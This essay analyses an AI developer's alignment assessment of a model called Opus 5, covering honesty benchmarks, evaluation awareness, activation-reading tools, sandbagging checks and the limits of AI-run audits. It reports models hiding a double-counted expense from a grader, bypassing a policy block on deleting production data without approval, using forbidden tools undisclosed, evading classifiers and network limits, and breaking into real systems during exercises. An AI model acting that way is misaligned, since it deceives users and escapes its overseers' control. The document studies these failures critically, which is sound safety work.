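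Opus 5 was still one of the strongest models on the benchmark. An August 2026 copy of Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* gives it 37 on a scale from −100 to 100, second only to Fable 5 at 43, with 61% of answers right against Fable 5's 65%. Under the original formula, these figures imply a hallucination rate of about 62%, so the run or the scoring may have changed since July. By September, Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first, at 44. The best score when the benchmark appeared in November 2025 was 4.8, so models have become much more reliable on these questions, despite Opus 5's extra guessing.

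### Pressure, disclosure and the overconfidence test

Ren and colleagues built MASK to test whether a model will contradict its beliefs when it has a reason to. They ask about a fact several times in neutral terms to establish what the model believes. A separate prompt then pressures the model to say something else, for instance by asking for text that would mislead the public. A statement that contradicts the model's belief counts as a lie, but dodging the question does not.

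Opus 5 lied slightly more often than Mythos Preview and Sonnet 5, and less often than the other models Anthropic tested. Small gaps deserve little weight because the automated scoring of Ren and colleagues agreed with human labels in 86.4% of a sample. The test is also a poor measure of bluffing. If a model answers the neutral questions inconsistently, it has no settled belief to contradict, so MASK does not record a lie and would miss many guesses.

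In the behavioral audit, Opus 5 improved greatly on intentionally deceiving users, omitting important information, and failing to disclose its own bad or lazy work. Only misrepresentation of files or tool results increased, and that slight rise was within the range of chance. These improvements may help explain the pilot users' complaints. If a model asserts too much at first but has become more willing to admit its mistakes later, users will see more retractions. Anthropic adds that the confessions can be over-dramatic or distracting.

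Opus 5 is also good at finding faults in work it inherits. Anthropic gave it small data-analysis projects with planted flaws, such as code that silently turned broken measurements into zeros. Opus 5 flagged the problem every time, as did Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. The test did not measure whether the model admits when its own answer is a guess, which takes a different kind of honesty.

This difference also explains the result that seems hardest to reconcile with the training review. Opus 5 beat all its predecessors on Anthropic's overconfidence test and came close to the maximum score. In the test, a teammate shows the model a command for an unfamiliar command-line tool and asks for something similar. The teammate's command would not have worked, and running a wrong command could change the system. Opus 5 almost always took the careful approach of reading the documentation before it tried anything.

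The test therefore measures whether a model looks something up when it can. The model can be careful about command syntax, but on the cube puzzle, a geometry problem where it had no manual to consult, it didn't say that it was guessing. Mowshowitz argues that a near-perfect score implies a problem with the test, given how often people saw overconfidence elsewhere. The test looks sound for the habit it covers, but its name implies a much broader test. Anthropic plans to develop new measures and scenarios for overconfidence.

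## How far the assessment can be trusted

If a test measures less than its name suggests, Anthropic can write a broader one. It is much harder to deal with a model that behaves well only because it has noticed it is being tested. Anthropic concedes that a sufficiently clever model could fool the assessment by hiding its intentions or abilities, and it ran several checks for this.

### Recognizing a test

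Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be in a test, and researchers call it verbalized when the model says so in its text. In the behavioral audit, Opus 5 verbalized it less often than Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5, which broke a recent pattern of increases. Anthropic doesn't know why. Opus 5 may have found the scenarios more convincing, in which case its behavior in them is better evidence of how it acts in real use. But it may have been just as suspicious without saying so, and then the lower count wouldn't make the audit's results more trustworthy.

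UK AISI's findings, which Anthropic reprints verbatim, show that Opus 5 is very good at recognizing tests when asked to. Given pairs of real data and synthetic reproductions, it picked out the real data with 95% accuracy. The other models ranged from 72% (Opus 4.7) to 88% (Mythos 5), with Mythos Preview at 84% and Opus 4.8 at 86%. Guessing would give 50%. When not asked, Opus 5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.8% of UK AISI's unprompted sabotage sessions and 2.8% of the sessions where it took over sabotage already under way. UK AISI attributes these low rates mainly to its new methods for making scenarios realistic.

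A model that can identify a test when asked doesn't necessarily do so unprompted. But UK AISI notes some evidence that models can act on a suspicion that they are being tested without stating it. UK AISI therefore can't be confident that good results on its tests, including Opus 5's near-zero rate of continued sabotage, carry over to real use. It also tested only a limited range of research-sabotage scenarios and no other route to harm.

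Anthropic thinks it unlikely that evaluation awareness significantly undermined its overall conclusions. Its main argument is that the audit could use real tools, internal code and real past sessions. This argument is fairly strong for coding work but weaker for misuse, because real tools don't make an invented fraudster more believable.

Anthropic also found that Opus 5 behaved more consistently across repeated runs than the other three models and matched its descriptions of itself more closely. But both measurements come from the audit itself, so a model that behaved differently outside it could score just as well.

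Anthropic ran a more direct experiment when it assessed Opus 4.8. It suppressed the model's internal signs of evaluation awareness and saw moderate increases in deception, important omissions and cooperation with misuse. The result was hard to interpret, because suppressing one meaningless internal pattern reduced the model's voiced suspicions of being tested about as much. Anthropic reports no such experiment in the Opus 5 alignment chapter, which is a pity given the unexplained drop.

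### Reading what the model does not write

A model's thinking text may leave out things that affect its answer, so Anthropic also looked at activations, the long lists of numbers that a language model converts words into before producing new ones. People can't easily decode these numbers, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) present a way to translate them in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The tool consists of two language models. The first, the verbalizer, turns an activation *h* into a short description *t*. The second, the reconstructor, gets only the description and tries to recover the original numbers as *ĥ*:

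*h* → *t* → *ĥ*.

The researchers train the two models together to bring *ĥ* as close to *h* as possible. A description that omits information the activation contained makes the numbers harder to recover, so training favors informative descriptions.

However, training does not directly reward true descriptions. In a later experiment, independent researchers started the verbalizer with deliberately implausible descriptions. The pair recovered activations nearly as well as one started with plausible descriptions, even though 99.3% of its descriptions were implausible. If this holds for larger models, a fluent description is weak evidence unless the model's later behavior supports it.

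Some of the Opus 5 readings have that support. In one session Anthropic describes, the model was auditing expenses and noticed that two overlapping rules would count the same receipt twice. It wrote in its thinking text that it would include both charges and mention the overlap. At the same point, the tool produced phrases such as "the grader likely won't care", although nobody had mentioned a grader. The model then reported the double-counted total without mentioning the overlap, which departed from its written plan whatever the activations meant.

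In another session, a policy block stopped the model from deleting rows from a production table. Its thinking text listed two options, a workaround or handing the job back to the user, and it chose the workaround without asking. The readings just before it acted suggested it assumed the user had approved, but the transcript contains no approval. This is worse than the case of the 120 deleted jobs, where the user had at least asked for a cleanup. It is also harder to catch, because the thinking text contains no false claim of consent that a reader could question.

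Anthropic also found that when the model invented facts, its activations often seemed to represent them as invented, which would mean those cases weren't just honest mistakes. The model appeared to recognize some destructive actions as destructive when it took them, and some users' requests as attempts to manipulate it. When it wrote notes for its own later sessions, the tool produced the term "self-preservation". Anthropic doesn't regard that as a concern in itself, because the phrasing was descriptive and didn't express a wish to survive.

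None of this shows how common such thoughts are, because Anthropic mostly picked early-snapshot transcripts that already looked suspicious, and a Claude-based investigator then looked specifically for mismatches between the model's activations and its words. Anthropic did estimate rates for Opus 4.8, finding internal signs of exploiting a grader in about 0.5% of sampled training episodes and similar written speculation in about 0.1%. The two figures are only loosely comparable, but they suggest that reading the text alone can miss most cases.

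The audit's own measures of the thinking text gave mixed results. Unfaithful thinking, meaning thinking text that would surprise someone who had read only the answer, fell significantly compared with Opus 4.8. Illegible thinking, which is hard for a person to follow, rose. In its training review, Anthropic did not find the drift into dense private notation that it had seen in Mythos 5, so the rise is probably milder than that drift. The drop in unfaithful thinking is welcome, but the measure only compares the thinking text with the answer, so it can't detect a thought that appears in neither.

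### Checks for sandbagging

Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) would undermine Anthropic's risk argument, which relies partly on Opus 5 being no more capable overall than Fable 5. Anthropic had an automated grader check 850 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities: 500 on biological and chemical weapons, 200 on cyberattacks and 150 on AI research. The grader scored 18 of them above the minimum for signs of sandbagging or general strangeness.

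In 16 of the 18 transcripts, the model found a way to earn extra points but declined to use it, usually because it considered this cheating. That lowers its score, but the extra points wouldn't have measured any real ability. The other two transcripts came from tasks about getting around the screening of DNA orders. In one, the model considered mentioning some limitations and possible fixes, but left them out because it decided they were out of scope. In the other, it had trouble with its tools and answered by hand, using a different setup from the one it had just described. Anthropic saw no sign that sandbagging had affected the results.

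The check would probably have caught frequent, openly planned sandbagging. If a random sample of *n* transcripts contains no cases, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. This limit is 0.35% for the whole sample and 2% for the AI research tests alone, assuming the grader missed no cases. But the grader read only text, and a model could sandbag without writing about it.

The other evidence is moderately reassuring. Opus 5 scored 162.1 on Anthropic's general capability index, close to Mythos 5's 161.3, so it wasn't hiding its ability across the board. It was weaker than Mythos 5 at exploiting software vulnerabilities, which could also result from selective sandbagging. Anthropic says it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, which is a simpler and more likely explanation.

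Opus 5 was better than earlier Opus models at carrying out a forbidden side task unnoticed, but much worse than Mythos Preview. Anthropic sees no reason in these results to trust its monitoring less than before.

### Claude models judging a Claude model

Claude models ran the audit's scenarios, scored the transcripts, summarized the training episodes and interpreted the readings of activations. Human experts read hundreds of transcripts, but the tests alone produced tens of thousands.

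Anthropic used a similar arrangement for Opus 4.8, and a critic of that card objected that agreement between closely related evaluators may reflect shared assumptions. If Claude models generally treat a bad habit as harmless, the investigator is less likely to probe for it and the judge is less likely to penalize it. A third Claude model checking their work would probably miss it too.

Self-favoritism can't explain the ranking, since the judge, Mythos 5, gave Opus 5 better scores than it gave itself. If the judge overlooked a bad habit that all four Claude models share, they would all score too well, which would distort their scores more than their order. The order could still change if one model had the habit much more than the others.

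Some evidence supports this worry. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises that were supposed to be simulated. Mythos 5, which carried out one of the break-ins, repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated despite strong signs that they were real. When Anthropic later ran new automated monitors over that transcript, the ones that read the model's reasoning missed the incident because the reasoning misled them too.

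But separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the results of individual actions without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognize that a system was real. A fresh copy of a model can therefore catch what the first copy explained away, as long as it doesn't read the explanation first, but the audit's judge does read the tested model's thinking text.

Anthropic also asked an instance of Mythos 5 to review a near-final draft of the alignment chapter. The instance could search many of Anthropic's internal Slack channels and direct other agents to help. It judged the draft "honest and often self-critical" and found no claim that misrepresented the internal findings it checked. Its complaint about overconfident claims and retractions relied on measurements from pilot use, which the chapter does not include.

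The review also found that the draft did not address Opus 5 directing other AI agents. Internal reports and early measurements suggested that Opus 5 can pass on claims from those agents without verifying them, and the audit covers little of this work. This is a serious gap for a model that Anthropic sells for long tasks, which often involve several agents. Anthropic revised the draft, called the review broadly reasonable, and plans to include multi-agent work in future assessments.

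The review is useful evidence that Anthropic didn't leave out the worries its staff were discussing. It can't show that the staff were worried about the right things, because the reviewer compared the chapter with internal discussions and did no new testing of Opus 5. UK AISI provides the main alignment check from outside the company, although it developed its realism methods with Anthropic.

### The best score and the best-aligned model

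Mowshowitz points out that the model with the best audit score is not necessarily the most aligned. A score can only reflect the situations that the test's designers thought of. Anthropic also tested snapshots throughout the later stages of training, so even without training on the audit's scenarios, it could end up favoring changes that raise the score more than they improve the model.

The break-ins show that even a large audit can miss severe misalignment if it lacks the relevant scenario. Anthropic acknowledges that its testing before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. That testing included an audit of about 1,600 scenarios, but no security exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted systems.

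Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and ran newer models through it. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also had the lowest rates of biased reasoning in a separate new test. These results support the July ranking, because Opus 5 did better than Mythos 5 on scenarios that didn't exist when Anthropic made the claim.

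The results are much less comforting about Opus 5 itself. A rate of 30% is high for an action that could damage a stranger's computer systems, even in an exercise that instructs the model to attack. In every case, Opus 5 first correctly stated that its environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the figure to the real world. That caution makes sense, but Mythos 5 also wrote that its environment was simulated during the incident that turned out to be real.

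Anthropic has since added tests for these behaviors. The September system card for Mythos 5.1 includes a section on possible blind spots in the audit and another on attacks outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 overall, but it was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints, misstate its inputs or falsely claim to have finished a task.

### What "no oversight evasion" leaves out

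The card's executive summary is more reassuring about oversight evasion than the chapter it draws on. Anthropic writes in the summary that monitoring found no sandbagging, malicious actions or "oversight evasion", but in the chapter it rules out only "long-horizon strategic oversight evasion", meaning a sustained plan to escape supervision.

The missing words matter because the same monitoring did find short-term evasion in the ordinary sense, such as the undisclosed use of a forbidden tool. Anthropic describes such cases in the chapter, and the summary mentions attempts to get around classifiers and network restrictions, so it wasn't hiding them. But someone who relies on the summary's sentence about oversight evasion will still believe a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Anthropic restored the qualification in the summary of its September card.

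### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's July rating of alignment risk as "very low" covers significantly harmful outcomes that misaligned actions by its models substantially enable. Anthropic kept its existing rating largely because it found that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5, showed no more concerning alignment properties, and was not good enough at covert action to reduce confidence in those findings. This comparison is a sensible shortcut, but it makes the rating for Opus 5 only as sound as the one for Fable 5.

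Mowshowitz found the rating unsurprising given the card's findings, but he objected that the autonomy tests are no longer informative and that Anthropic is going on "vibes". Anthropic partly agrees. Opus 5 beat the top human thresholds on all but two of its automated AI research tasks, so the company now relies mainly on its staff's experience working with the model. Automating AI research is a separate risk, but this reliance illustrates how much of the wider assessment has come to depend on judgment.

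The rating has no probability attached, so a one-word change is hard to interpret. In June, Anthropic corrected "low" to "very low" in the summary of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card to match the body. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised the estimate from "very low" to "low" in its August Risk Report, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. In its September card, Anthropic explains that the change reflects greater uncertainty after those incidents.

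The August report covers models as of 15 July, before Opus 5 came out, so it doesn't reassess Opus 5. But Anthropic had based Opus 5's rating on its assessment of earlier models. The rating for those models has since risen to "low", and nothing in the July argument supports a lower rating for Opus 5.

There is no evidence that Opus 5 took part in the incidents. Anthropic counts four and attributes them to an early version of Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unnamed internal research model. The research model was probably not Opus 5, although both are roughly as capable as Mythos 5, because Anthropic identifies the early Opus 4.6 by name and discusses Opus 5 separately as a newer model. Mythos 5 was also involved in a further incident during UK AISI's own security testing, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

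The timing is still awkward. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July and stopped all cyber evaluations that day, after finding signs that Claude may have reached the internet. It released Opus 5 the next day, with a "very low" rating and no mention of the review in the card's section on alignment risk. One day was far too short to work out what had happened, but Anthropic could have added a sentence saying that the review had begun.
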